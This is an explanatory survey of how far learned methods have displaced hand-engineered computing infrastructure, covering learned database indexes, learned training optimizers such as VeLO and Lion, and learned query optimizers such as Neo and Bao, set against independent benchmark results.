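# How often learned methods have replaced hand-engineered computing infrastructure

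## What it means for a learned method to replace hand-built infrastructure

Computing infrastructure is the layer of machines and software beneath the programs people use. It includes databases, operating systems, networks, compilers (which translate source code into machine instructions), processors and the buildings that house them. Experts designed nearly all of it by hand. Since about 2016, researchers and companies have tried to give parts of that work to learned methods, which are systems whose decisions or designs come from training on data or from automated search rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The attempts with a substantial public record cover database indexes, query optimizers, video streaming, network congestion control, data-centre cooling, chip floorplans and compiler heuristics. They also cover routines for sorting and matrix multiplication, code in Google's data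 centres that the company's AlphaEvolve system has rewritten, and circuits that language models have revised for production chips.

How much these attempts have replaced depends on a handful of terms that people in the field use loosely, starting with "replace".

### Why experts tune so much by hand

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a good-enough answer quickly. Computing infrastructure relies on many heuristics because the exact answer is often out of reach. For example, a web cache keeps copies of popular files close to the people who request them. When the cache is full, it must remove a file to make room for a new one. Ideally it would remove the file that nobody will request for the longest time, but that depends on future requests. Engineers therefore use a rule, and the classic one, least recently used, removes the file that has gone longest without a request. It takes little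 computation and usually works well, but it fails badly when someone reads once through a huge batch of files, because each of those files pushes out an older one that people still want.

Computer systems are full of hand-written rules that have to work in the general case, whatever traffic a particular system carries, according to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019). Specialised rules perform better, but someone has to write them. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best rule for evicting items from a cache depends on the cache's size and on the mix of new and repeated requests. Experts therefore keep adapting rules to new workloads, slowly and by hand. According to the same paper, the Linux kernel often runs second-rate policies for years because improving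 them takes rare skills and too much labour.

### Online models and offline search

An online model is a trained model that makes decisions while the system is running. Offline search happens in advance, and engineers can check its output (a piece of code, a query plan, a circuit, a layout) before anyone relies on it.

A learned database index is an example of an online model. An index takes a key, such as a customer number, and returns the location of that customer's record. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) observed that an index is therefore already a kind of model, so a trained model could do the same job. Suppose a sorted list holds a million customer numbers, spread fairly evenly between 1 and 2,000,000. A straight line fitted to them predicts that customer 500,000 will be near position 250,000. The prediction will be slightly off, so the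 database searches the neighbouring positions until it finds the record. The database computes a new prediction from the line at every lookup, and the line may no longer fit if a large block of new numbers arrives.

In offline search, a program might look for a shorter way to sort three numbers. It proposes sequences of machine instructions, runs them, keeps the ones that are correct and short, and varies those. Three numbers can be arranged in only thirteen ways, counting ties, so tests can cover every case for a routine that only compares and moves numbers. The result is a few lines of code. The search may take weeks on expensive hardware, but it adds no time to later sorts.

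That difference in who waits explains much of the trouble with online models. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) lists five drawbacks of keeping a model on the live path. Even a tiny neural network may take longer than the operation it should speed up, such as choosing what to evict from a cache, which can take nanoseconds. Workloads drift, so the model needs retraining. Rare cases barely appear in the training data. A pipeline of training jobs, monitoring and version control replaces a fifty-line rule. The work also requires people who understand both machine learning and the system.

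Tan argues that code which an AI writes in advance escapes all five at once. This seems too generous, at least on drift. Dwivedula and colleagues built PolicySmith, in which a language model writes eviction rules for a cache. Each search ran for 20 rounds of 25 candidate rules. An automatic evaluator replayed one recorded stream of storage requests through a simulator and scored each rule by its misses, and the two best rules so far went back to the language model as examples. One resulting rule beat every hand-written rival on 48% of the recordings in its collection, and at least one rival matched or beat it on the rest. Code found by search can fit past traffic too closely, just as a neural network can. Tan answers that an AI can rewrite the code when traffic changes, which is fair, but the change must first be detected, and Tan counts that among the hard unsolved problems.

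Reinforcement learning (RL) can be used for either approach. An RL system learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. It does not need to be given correct answers, which helps when nobody knows them. The trained network can run live as an online model, or the training can serve as an offline search that produces one fixed design.

### Judging a win

Improvements from a learned method are measured against a hand-engineered baseline, which is an algorithm, tool or rule set built by experts. A weak or badly tuned baseline can make almost any method look good. PolicySmith was compared with fourteen cache eviction rules, a fairly demanding test, and its rules matched or beat all of them on the recordings that had guided their own searches. However, GDSF, an existing rule, still had the best average score over each whole collection of recordings.

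The score itself may be misleading. Researchers steer training or search with a proxy metric, a stand-in for the quantity that matters, when that quantity is slow or expensive to measure. A cache's operator cares about how long users wait and what the service costs, but PolicySmith's evaluator counted misses. PolicySmith's rules also reorder a queue at each access, which takes more work than a simple rule does, and a miss count leaves out that work.

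A learned method can improve average performance and still cause many regressions, cases in which it does worse than the system it replaces. Operators worry most about tail latency, the delay on the slowest few requests. They often quote the 99th percentile, or p99, which is the delay that 99 requests in 100 stay under. If a web page needs a hundred requests and each independently has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tan notes that training on average error makes this problem worse, because a model can give up performance in the tail for a small gain in the common case.

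Engineers guard against such failures with a fallback, a hand-built method that takes over when the learned one looks wrong or unsafe. With a good fallback, the combined system should do no worse than the fallback alone. According to Tan, this holds only if the switch is quick and reversible and the learned component has not corrupted any data before the switch.

### Four displacement levels

Displacement level is how much of a hand-built system's job a learned method has taken over in production, meaning live use on real workloads rather than a benchmark or prototype.

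| Level | What the learned method does | The same thing in a web cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no known production use | A new eviction rule wins in a simulator |
| 1 | Advises or tunes a hand-built system | A model adjusts the settings of a rule that engineers wrote |
| 2 | Replaces one decision or routine inside the system | A model, or code from a search, picks the file to evict, and hand-built code does everything else |
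| 3 | Replaces the whole system | The learned system stores, finds and evicts the files |

Google's work on far memory, a slower and cheaper store for data that programs rarely use, is a level 1 case. *Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) reports that an automatic tuner made the system 5% more effective after experts had spent months tuning it by hand. The tuner changed only the settings of a mechanism that stayed hand-built. Tan's list of deployed models includes a level 2 case, a learned eviction rule in a large content-delivery network (caches spread around the world).

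The level records how much of the job has moved to the learned method, not how firmly the operator has committed to it. A benchmark win requires the least commitment, since it comes from stored data under conditions the researchers chose. Even a genuine win can predict little about production. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) treated an earlier system, BOURBON, as a research prototype that left open whether learned indexes would affect a real production system. In a pilot, the method handles a slice of live traffic while engineers watch and keep an easy way to switch back. Default use requires more commitment, since the method now meets workloads that nobody picked for it and serves people who may not know it is there. Deleting the old system requires the most, because engineers then rely on the new one even for cases they have not thought of.

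Requiring removal of the old code is also a strict standard, because it eliminates the fallback. Tan would not call a system "AI-native" unless it keeps a verified fallback with no AI in it. A careful operator might therefore keep the old code indefinitely, even where the learned method does nearly all the work, so its survival is weak evidence that the method failed.

A high level also doesn't imply that an AI is in charge. Tan separates the question of which component makes a decision from the question of who may change that component. A learned index in a production database makes decisions, but people installed it and maintain it, so it gets no grade on Tan's scale of autonomy. An AI agent that rewrites eviction code whenever an engineer asks does get a grade, even though no model runs while the cache is running.

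### The other "learned optimizer"

"Optimizer" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A database's query optimizer chooses how to carry out a request for data. In machine learning, an optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, and a learned optimizer is a small network that updates the weights of another network. The machine-learning kind has its own history.

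At each training step the computer works out a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The simplest rule moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

new weights = old weights − α × gradient

Here α, the learning rate, is a number that people choose by experiment. The popular Adam, and its variant AdamW, also keep running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and use them to scale that weight's step. A learned optimizer puts a trained network U in place of the formula:

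new weights = old weights − U(gradient, other statistics)

The largest attempt came from Google, where Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained such a network, *VeLO*, on a wide variety of small learning problems. Training used between 1,000 and 4,000 TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, more than four times faster on about half of them and more than sixteen times faster on over 14%. The team wrote that users did not need to tune anything.

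*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) then compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at default settings on four workloads from the independent MLCommons benchmark: image classification, reconstruction of MRI scans, prediction on molecular graphs and prediction of ad clicks. The benchmark scores optimizers from 0 to 1, with 1 for reaching the target fastest on every workload. For speed in reducing training error, measured by the clock, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. The results also undercut the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because it must be told in advance how many steps training will last, and its performance depended heavily on that number. With 75% of the full count, it reached the ad-click training target in time but missed the molecular one, and with the full count it reached the molecular target but missed the ad-click one.

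The one real exception was on validation data, which the model does not see in training. There VeLO scored 0.71 by wall-clock time, against 0.49 for the best standard optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO did better because its slower steps in effect stopped training early, and several of the workloads get worse on validation data if trained too long. The tests covered only four workloads, none of them a language model. Still, the evidence against the main speed claim looks solid.

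Later researchers have trained learned optimizers with far less compute. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put VeLO's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3 and report that VeLO failed to generalise to tasks beyond 600 million parameters. Their own optimizer took 4.5 GPU-hours to train and ran stably on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved on that optimizer with less than seven GPU-hours of training. Their version beat both Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, and well-tuned AdamW on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took 0.87 GPU-hours to train and beat Adam on a small image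 model.

Large training runs are far bigger than any of these tests, and those with public recipes use hand-designed optimizers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time (*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that its developers used Muon for most of the network and AdamW for the rest. Muon treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole and evens it out so that no single direction dominates. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) finds that most leading open mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only part of the network, now train with Muon, though NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) still calls Adam-style methods the most common choice for training language models. *On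 MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) finds only Muon, its variants and AdamW among the highest-scoring models whose makers disclose an optimizer. Some developers disclose nothing, so one of them could be using a learned optimizer, but there is no public evidence of this. For large language models, VeLO and its successors are at level 0.

Offline search has done better at the same job. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched over small programs instead of training a network, and found Lion, a short update rule that needs less memory than Adam. Google put Lion into production in the model that predicts clicks on its search ads, which makes it a level 2 replacement in that system. On language modelling, Lion performed about as well as Adam or somewhat better, and in some settings the gains were not statistically significant.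 *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that because Lion is a readable rule, people can analyse it and compare it directly with hand-designed ones, but cautions that a rule found on small proxy tasks needs careful validation before it is used in a full-scale run.

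## Learned database indexes

Most databases find records with a B-tree, an index that arranges keys in a hierarchy of pages. The top page holds keys that divide the records into ranges, and a pointer to a lower page for each range. The database finds the right range, follows its pointer and repeats until it reaches the record. Kraska and colleagues gave an example with 100 million records and 100 keys to a page. Searching the top page narrows the candidates to 1 million, the next page to 10,000 and the third to 100, and searching the fourth finds the record. Searching each page takes about 50 processor cycles. Fetching a page takes another 50 to 100 cycles if it is not already in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory.

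A B-tree assumes nothing about the keys, which makes it dependable and sometimes wasteful. If the keys ran from 1 to 100 million with no gaps, each key would be its own position and the database would not need a tree. Kraska and colleagues put the general case in terms of the cumulative distribution function, F, which gives the fraction of keys that are less than or equal to a given key. For N sorted keys,

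position ≈ F(key) × N

Any index over sorted data approximates the keys' cumulative distribution function, F, which gives the fraction of keys at or below a given key. If that fraction is 37% in a table of a million keys, the key is near position 370,000. A B-tree approximates F with a step function that has one step per page, while a learned index fits F with lines or curves.

A learned index needs fewer comparisons when its model predicts key positions accurately. Binary search, which halves the candidates at each comparison, needs about 20 comparisons to find one key among 1,000,000, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If a model's predictions are never more than 63 places off, the key must be in the predicted slot or one of the 63 on either side. Searching these 127 slots takes at most 7 comparisons, because 2⁷ is 128. A straight-line model therefore replaces the other 13 comparisons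 with one multiplication and one addition. At 8 bytes each, the 127 keys also fit in about a kilobyte, so the search stays in one small stretch of memory, whereas the first jumps of a full binary search land far apart. A B-tree avoids many of those long jumps too, because its top pages stay in the cache, so a learned index gains less over a B-tree than over plain binary search.

### The recursive model index

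A learned index must predict a key's position quickly and with a small error. The first attempt by Kraska and colleagues was far too slow. They trained one small neural network on 200 million timestamps from a web server, and a prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds (ns), against roughly 300 ns for a B-tree lookup. Part of the delay came from TensorFlow, the machine-learning software they used, which is built for much larger models. Accuracy was also a problem because the distribution of real keys looks smooth overall but is jagged in detail. A single model easily gets within thousands of places of the right answer but needs far more computation to get within a hundred.

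Their solution, the recursive model index (RMI), splits the job among many small models. A two-stage version takes four steps to build:

1. Train a top model on all N keys to predict each key's position.
2. Send each key to one of M second-stage models, choosing number M × prediction ÷ N, rounded down. With 200 million keys and 10,000 models, a key with a predicted position of 73.4 million goes to model 3,670.
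3. Train each second-stage model, usually a straight line, on only the keys it received, which is 20,000 on average.
4. Run every key through the finished index and record the worst overestimate and underestimate of each second-stage model.

A lookup runs the top model, which selects a second-stage model to predict the key's position. The lookup then searches every slot within that model's recorded maximum error, which guarantees that it finds any stored key. If a model's maximum error is too large, the builder can replace that model with a small B-tree, so an index over data that no line fits would become a B-tree.

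Kraska and colleagues compared the RMI with a production-quality B-tree holding 128 keys per page:

| Keys | B-tree | Best learned index |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million map longitudes | 265 ns, 13.11 MB | 82 ns, 1.53 MB |
| 200 million web-log timestamps | 260 ns, 12.98 MB | 126 ns, 3.05 MB |
| 190 million synthetic (log-normal) numbers | 263 ns, 12.46 MB | 146 ns, 3.05 MB |
| 10 million document IDs (text) | 1,288 ns, 3.28 MB | 1,155 ns, 1.22 MB |

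"The Case for Learned Index Structures" is best known for reporting lookups up to 70% faster than a B-tree's with an order of magnitude less memory. Those figures come from map data, which lie fairly close to a line. The web log result is more impressive, because lookup time halved even though class timetables, holidays and lunch breaks make the timestamps very hard to learn. On text, the gain was about 10% and required a special search method. With ordinary search, the same model was slower than the B-tree. All of the tests only read data, from a single sorted array in memory. Kraska and colleagues listed write-heavy workloads as an open problem and said they weren't proposing to replace traditional indexes completely.

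### Two early replies

Thomas Neumann, a database researcher at the Technical University of Munich, responded that same month in *The case for B-Tree index structures* (Database Architects, 2017). Neumann wrote that a neural network is only one way to approximate F, and that a B-tree can provide another. Its pages list keys with their positions, so the database can interpolate between two neighbouring keys to estimate a position instead of searching the page. On log-normal data, this interpolating B-tree took 156 to 171 ns, compared with the 152 to 178 ns Google had reported. Neumann warned that the comparison might not be fair, because Google had not released its code and the machines differed.

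The Google researchers replied under the post that they had tried the idea early on and found it about half as fast as their best learned index. A version of their paper that cites the post gives 280 ns for an interpolating B-tree and 105 ns for a learned index of the same size. Neither side had run the other's code, so these numbers are weak evidence. The two sides agreed more in principle than their titles suggest. The Google researchers accepted that other functions might beat neural networks, and their 105 ns index used only linear regressions. Neumann's objection about updates held up better. Engineers know how to keep a B-tree fast while data changes, but at the time nobody knew how to do that for a learned model.

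Stanford DAWN's *Don't Throw Out Your Algorithms Book Just Yet* (2018), by Peter Bailis and co-authors, addressed a different part of the paper, hash tables. A hash table uses a formula to spread keys across slots, and when two keys land in the same slot, a lookup has to follow a chain of entries. Kraska and colleagues had trained a model to spread the keys more evenly. The Stanford team instead used cuckoo hashing, an existing method that gives each key two possible buckets. Cuckoo hashing left 1% of the slots empty, compared with 5% to 20% for the learned version, and took nearly half the time per lookup.

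### Error bounds and inserts

Two designs from 2020 supplied much of what the RMI lacked. One of them, the PGM-index by Paolo Ferragina and Giorgio Vinciguerra, lets an engineer set the maximum error in advance, whereas the RMI's errors are known only after training. The engineer picks a limit, ε, and the algorithm covers the sorted keys with as few straight segments as possible such that no prediction misses by more than ε places. It then treats the first keys of those segments as a new sorted list and repeats the process until one segment is left. Each level of a lookup searches at most 2ε + 1 slots, so ε = 63 gives the 127 slots of the earlier example. This limit holds for any data, though data that straight segments fit poorly makes the index larger.

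Inserts are harder because adding a key at position 500,000 in a tightly packed array of a million keys shifts half a million others by one, making the model wrong about all of them. The updatable PGM-index collects new keys in separate small indexes and merges them from time to time. This makes inserts fast, but a lookup may have to search several indexes. ALEX, the other 2020 design, leaves gaps in its arrays. It puts a new key where the model predicts and, if that slot is full, shifts the neighbouring keys towards the nearest gap. It also keeps running estimates of the work its searches and inserts require, and expands, splits or retrains a section when that work grows too much.

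### Tests on data that does not change

In 2020, researchers from both sides of the original argument, including Kraska and Neumann, published a joint test. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, by Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, compared well-tuned learned and traditional indexes on four real datasets, using read-only lookups in memory. Learned indexes won, but not on the dataset of OpenStreetMap locations, which lose their natural order when two-dimensional positions are converted to single numbers. Marcus and colleagues also warned that synthetic data gives learned indexes an "unfair" advantage, because random-number generators follow simple formulas that a model can learn. The log-normal test at the centre of the 2017 exchange used synthetic data of this kind.

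In *Hist-Tree*, Crotty questioned why learned indexes were outperforming traditional ones. Learned indexes assume that the data is sorted and does not change, but the traditional indexes in the comparisons did not exploit those assumptions. Crotty designed a traditional index that did, and it beat three learned indexes, including the RMI and the PGM-index, by as much as 1.8 to 2.7 times. This suggests that some of the earlier gains came from comparing specialised indexes with general-purpose ones.

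Better B-trees then took away most of the speed advantage. *A Comparative Study of Compressed, Learned, and Traditional Indexing Methods* (Bellomo, Cianci and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 indexes on 12 static datasets, eight real and four synthetic, of 1 million to 800 million numbers. The indexes included B-trees that use SIMD instructions, which compare many numbers at once. One such instruction can check sixteen 32-bit keys, so each step down the tree picks one of 17 branches, and about seven steps are enough for 200 million keys. The SIMD B-trees had faster lookups than the learned indexes on all 12 datasets, although the RMI, ALEX and the newer PLEX came close on some. Compressed indexes, which shrink the data itself, were two to three times slower or worse.

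This result is persuasive because Bellomo and colleagues gave trees the same parallel hardware that Kraska and colleagues had argued would favour models, and because one of the team, Ferragina, co-invented the PGM-index, a learned index. The team's own trees were the fastest in the main tests, but in a separate run on evenly spread 32-bit numbers, an outside SIMD tree took 99 ns per lookup against 110 ns for the team's, with about 200 million numbers. The team's SIMD B-trees work on their own copy of the keys, so a learned index, which adds very little memory, is still the best choice when the data is already sorted and must not be copied or reordered.

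### Hard data, writes and threads

A working database also takes in new records, often from many threads (streams of work that run at the same time). In *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?*, Wongkham, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested these conditions on ten real datasets, most with 200 million keys, and varied the share of writes from 0% to 100%. They also measured how hard each dataset is to learn by counting the straight segments needed to fit it. They did this once with a loose error limit of 4,096 places, to capture the overall shape, and once with a limit of 32, to capture local bumps. The data on gene locations, for example, is smooth overall but very bumpy locally.

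In a study by Wongkham and colleagues, the best learned index running on a single thread beat the best traditional one in more than 80% of the combinations of data and workload. It lost only on hard data with at least 50% writes. This is because a learned index usually finds where a new key belongs faster than a traditional index does, but then spends longer making room for it. On harder data, the learned index ALEX had to shift more keys per insert. Wongkham and colleagues concluded that most real datasets are easy, which favors learned indexes. However, the comparison used whichever learned index was best in each case, and an operator has to choose one in advance.

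The results were less favourable to learned indexes with 24 threads. LIPP, a learned index that had led many of the single-thread tests, updates usage counts in every node on the path to an insert, so all the threads compete to write to the top node. ALEX took over most of LIPP's lead, but only in a version that Wongkham and colleagues had modified for concurrent use, and ART, a hand-built index, regained the lead on some of the easy datasets when writes were heavy. Memory savings were also smaller than earlier comparisons had suggested, because those had often counted only the upper layers of an index. With the bottom layer included, learned indexes were at most 3.2 times smaller than traditional ones, and HOT, a traditional index, was smaller than all the learned ones. When the researchers loaded ALEX with easy keys and then inserted hard ones, its throughput fell by up to 52%, whereas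 that of the traditional indexes hardly changed. The researchers judged the modified ALEX "almost ready" and advised that index-selection tools and query optimizers should take the hardness of the data into account.

*Learned Index* (Sun, Zhou and Li, 2023) reported less favourable results. It compared ten learned indexes with four traditional ones on five real datasets, four of numbers and one of web addresses. On each number dataset a learned index had the fastest lookups, but no single learned index beat the traditional ones on all four. Learned indexes showed no advantage on text, on range queries (requests for every key between two values) or in concurrent use. When every new key was larger than all the old ones, as is common with order numbers and timestamps, an ordinary B-tree and a learned index closely modelled on it did best. The disagreement with Wongkham and colleagues about concurrency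 probably arises because the two studies tested different designs, since Sun and colleagues list ALEX and LIPP as not supporting concurrent use.

Learned indexes defer work, which worsens their tail latency. Gaps and buffers absorb most inserts quickly, but when one runs out of space, a request has to wait while the index merges or retrains. B-tree pages are small and uniform, so they split quickly, whereas a single ALEX node can grow to 16 megabytes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *HIRE* that ALEX, the PGM-index and LIPP all had higher tail latency than a B-tree on difficult data under a mix of inserts, deletes and range queries. Wongkham and colleagues had found low tail latency in most learned indexes, but they timed lookups and inserts separately, and even then ALEX and LIPP were slow at the 99.9th percentile when inserting difficult data.

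Zhang and colleagues propose an index, also called HIRE, as a remedy. It keeps the balanced shape of a B-tree, uses models where the data is nearly linear and B-tree-like pages elsewhere, and retrains in the background. On the OpenStreetMap data, it cut tail latency by up to 37% compared with a B-tree and by up to 68% compared with ALEX. Removing the B-tree-like pages reduced its throughput on that data by 26%. HIRE is an in-memory prototype, and no outside group has yet published a test of it. Still, designers seem to be moving toward hybrid designs, and *SAIL*, another hybrid, appeared in November 2026.

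### Learned indexes in working databases

Kraska and colleagues had suggested that learned indexes might work well in Bigtable, Google's large distributed database, because it reads data from disk in very large blocks. A Google team that included Kraska and two of his original co-authors tried this in 2020. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* reported significantly better read latency and throughput for Bigtable as a whole, which is a more demanding measure than the speed of the index alone. This system remains the closest that a learned index has come to large-scale service, but no public account shows that Google made it Bigtable's default.

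RocksDB, a storage engine used at Meta, Uber and Netflix, looks like an even better fit for learned indexes. It collects new records in a small table in memory, writes the table to a sorted file when it is full, and never changes that file. Each file needs an index, but the index never has to handle inserts. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on Neumann's 2017 post, and Neumann agreed that learned models might suit data that never changes.

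In *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*, Vashisth, Kemme and their co-authors (2026) test learned indexing with a system called MountDB. For data on disk, MountDB trains a PGM-index on the first key of each block, with ε = 1, so a record must be in the predicted block or one of its two neighbours. The system fetches all three blocks in a single read, and it makes blocks a third of their usual size to avoid reading three times as much data.

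The table in memory was harder to replace. When the table could hold a gigabyte, the concurrent version of ALEX took in writes up to three times as fast as RocksDB's own structure. But RocksDB's tables normally hold only 64 megabytes, and at full speed one fills up in about 0.4 seconds, roughly a third of the time ALEX needs to adapt to the keys. Because ALEX had to start over with each new table, it did no better than RocksDB's structure and sometimes worse. MountDB solves this by copying the layout of an earlier table into each new one and refreshing the copy every ten tables.

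On datasets of about 55 gigabytes, MountDB handled up to 1.3 times as many writes as RocksDB and up to 1.77 times as many reads. With very small records, it handled up to 1.5 times as many writes and 2.8 times as many reads. When the researchers forced lookups to go to disk, however, the difference nearly disappeared, because most of the time was spent waiting for the disk. The smaller index also saved little space, since RocksDB's own index takes up only 0.45% of each file. MountDB supports only numeric keys. It can be much faster when most of the data is in memory, but many production databases are far larger than memory.

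PostgreSQL's developers considered learned indexes at about the same time as Google's experiment and showed little enthusiasm. In *Learned Index*, a message to their mailing list, Balasubramanyam had asked whether a database would have to rebuild a neural network every time someone changed a row. In *ML-based indexing*, Keller later revived another thread to ask whether PostgreSQL had made any progress towards a learned index. In April, Geoghegan (2021), a developer who has worked on PostgreSQL's B-trees, argued that nobody needs to make a case for a data structure that works well. Flack (2021) asked how showing that it works well would differ from making a case. These are the views of a few individuals, but B-trees are still PostgreSQL's default index. Newer systems also use B-trees. CedarDB (2025), a database company, explains that it keeps its data in them because they use processor caches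 well and let hundreds of threads work at once, two areas where learned indexes have struggled.

Vashisth and Kemme state that production systems do not yet use learned indexes, although their abstract says more cautiously that adoption is limited. They attribute this to the lack of a learned index that handles concurrent updates and disk storage as well as a B-tree, and to the complicated changes that most prototypes require. That puts learned indexes at level 0. Companies do not always disclose what runs inside their databases, so this level could be wrong. If Google has started using its Bigtable index on live data without announcing it, that would be a level 2 case.

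## Learned query optimizers

An index helps a database find records, and the query optimizer decides whether to use it. People write database requests in SQL, which describes the result they want but not how to get it. Suppose an analyst asks for every order by a customer in Paris that included a discontinued product. The data is in three tables, and the database has to match rows between them, which is called a join. It could join customers to orders first, or orders to products, and it can do each join in several ways. A query plan specifies the sequence of joins and the method for each.

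Two join methods come up repeatedly in this field. A loop join takes each row of one table and looks up its matches in the other. A hash join reads both tables once and matches their rows in memory. If ten customers qualify and the orders table holds a million rows, a loop join needs ten index lookups, while a hash join reads all million rows. If 500,000 customers qualify, the loop join makes 500,000 scattered lookups and the hash join is probably much faster. The right choice therefore depends on how many customers qualify, which is known only once the query runs.

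### A design from the 1970s

A standard query optimizer lists possible plans, estimates how many rows each step will produce, uses a formula to turn those estimates into a cost, and picks the plan with the lowest cost. IBM's System R pioneered this approach in the 1970s. Yuanyuan Tian's June 2026 survey from inside Microsoft, *Query Optimization in the Wild*, finds that most optimizers in commercial use still follow it, usually through two later frameworks, Volcano and Cascades, that made it easier to add rules.

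Hand-engineered query optimizers take a great deal of work. According to Ryan Marcus's January 2026 slides, *Next Steps for Learned Query Optimization*, PostgreSQL's optimizer has 42,000 lines of code, SQL Server's has more than a million, and Oracle's has a team of 45 to 55 full-time staff. Marcus led the 2020 comparison of learned indexes and has worked on most of the best-known learned optimizers.

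Optimizers' row-count estimates go wrong mainly because they assume that conditions are independent. Suppose 1% of a million customers live in Paris and 2% live in France. An optimizer that multiplies the two fractions estimates that 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200 customers meet both conditions. The true number is 10,000, since everyone in Paris lives in France. The estimate is 50 times too low, and the error carries into every later join. If a second condition adds another 50-fold underestimate, the result is 2,500 times too low.

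Tian lists other assumptions that no longer hold, including that queries run one at a time and that one kind of cost, such as reading from disk, dominates the rest. Tian also cites a study in which every database tested routinely made large errors in estimating row counts. A simple cost formula was good enough in that study because the row count errors were much larger than the formula's.

### Neo and Bao

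Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the whole optimizer with a learned one, *Neo*. They had PostgreSQL's optimizer plan a sample of queries and recorded how long each plan took to run. They then trained a neural network on those records to predict the final running time of any plan, including a partial one. For a new query, Neo starts with the individual tables and repeatedly extends the most promising partial plan until it is complete. After the database runs the plan, Neo adds the measured time to its training data.

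Neo, a learned query optimizer, started from an existing optimizer, which cut its training time from days or weeks to hours. A system that learned from nothing would spend most of its training running bad plans, because they take longer than good ones. Neo roughly matched the optimizers of Oracle and Microsoft on those companies' own database engines, and sometimes beat them. It handled only certain kinds of query and had to train again for each new database. It also kept hand-written rules that guarantee correct answers, so a bad plan could be slow but could not return a wrong result.

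Two years after Neo, six of the eight people who built it helped propose a less ambitious approach in *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2021). The team began by arguing that no learned optimizer, including Neo, was yet practical. Training could take days, and a change in the data could require more. Some queries ran a hundred times slower than before. Administrators could not see why the network had chosen a plan, and none of the systems supported all of standard SQL.

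Bao leaves the existing optimizer in place and gives it hints, which are switches such as "do not use loop joins". For each query, the optimizer in the PostgreSQL version draws up a plan under each of 48 combinations of hints, and a neural network predicts how long each plan would take. Bao usually runs the plan with the shortest predicted time, but sometimes tries one that the network is unsure about, to learn from the result. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which Bao measures the running time only of the plan it chooses.

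Marcus's favourite example comes from the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 hand-written queries about films:

| Query | PostgreSQL's own plan | With loop joins turned off |
|---|---|---|
| 16b | 60.2 s | 21.2 s |
| 24b | 0.4 s | 19.7 s |

PostgreSQL chooses a loop join in query 16b because it underestimates the number of rows. Turning off loop joins for both 16b and 24b would cut their total running time from 60.6 to 40.9 seconds, but 24b would run nearly fifty times slower. Choosing separately for each query whether to turn them off brings the total down to 21.6 seconds, and Bao only has to learn to make this choice well.

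Bao needed about an hour of training to beat PostgreSQL. But the ordinary optimizer must plan each query many times, which is a drawback if most queries are short. Bao is also limited to plans that some combination of hints can produce. Pandian, Laptev, Marcus and others later built AutoSteer, which automates the search for useful hints. They applied it to five open-source databases and tested it on a production workload from Meta.

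### Independent tests

Marcus's slides name 14 learned optimizers and mention at least 29 more. The teams that built them compared most of them with PostgreSQL, each using its own settings and its own split of queries into training and test sets. The split matters because the 113 benchmark queries come from only 33 templates. For example, queries 16a and 16b join the same tables and differ only in their filters, so an optimizer trained on 16a may already have learned a good join order for 16b.

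Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023), in *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, ran the same tests on five learned optimizers. They split the queries into training and test sets in three ways. The easiest split held back one variant of each template for testing, a harder one divided the queries at random, and the hardest kept whole templates out of training. They counted both the time each system spent choosing a plan and the time the plan took to run.

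PostgreSQL did best in almost all the experiments. On the easiest split of the film benchmark, PostgreSQL and the learned systems Bao and HybridQO each ran the test queries in about 30 seconds, but Bao took 8.5 seconds longer to plan them, which made it 25% slower overall. Neo took 93 seconds to run the queries and Balsa took 134. LEON's plans ran in 58 seconds but took 9.6 hours to choose. HybridQO was the strongest learned system and clearly beat PostgreSQL on a few test sets. The systems that trained longest did worst. Bao trained for about 2 hours and LEON for more than 110.

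It is harder to say how much the earlier train/test splits inflated the results of learned optimizers. Bao and HybridQO did perform worse when whole query templates were missing from their training data. But Neo and Balsa performed worse on the supposedly easiest split than on the random one, and leakage should have the opposite effect. Lehmann and colleagues make a convincing case that results from different splits cannot be compared, but a weaker case that leakage explains the earlier wins.

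Lehmann and colleagues' tests put Bao at some disadvantage, because it had originally trained on 2,500 queries and they trained it on only the training part of a 113-query benchmark. However, earlier comparisons of Balsa and LEON with PostgreSQL had switched off two of PostgreSQL's methods for reading tables without explanation. Lehmann and colleagues found that this significantly changed the running times of 24 queries. One ran 5.5 times faster with the methods off, and another ran 2.4 times slower.

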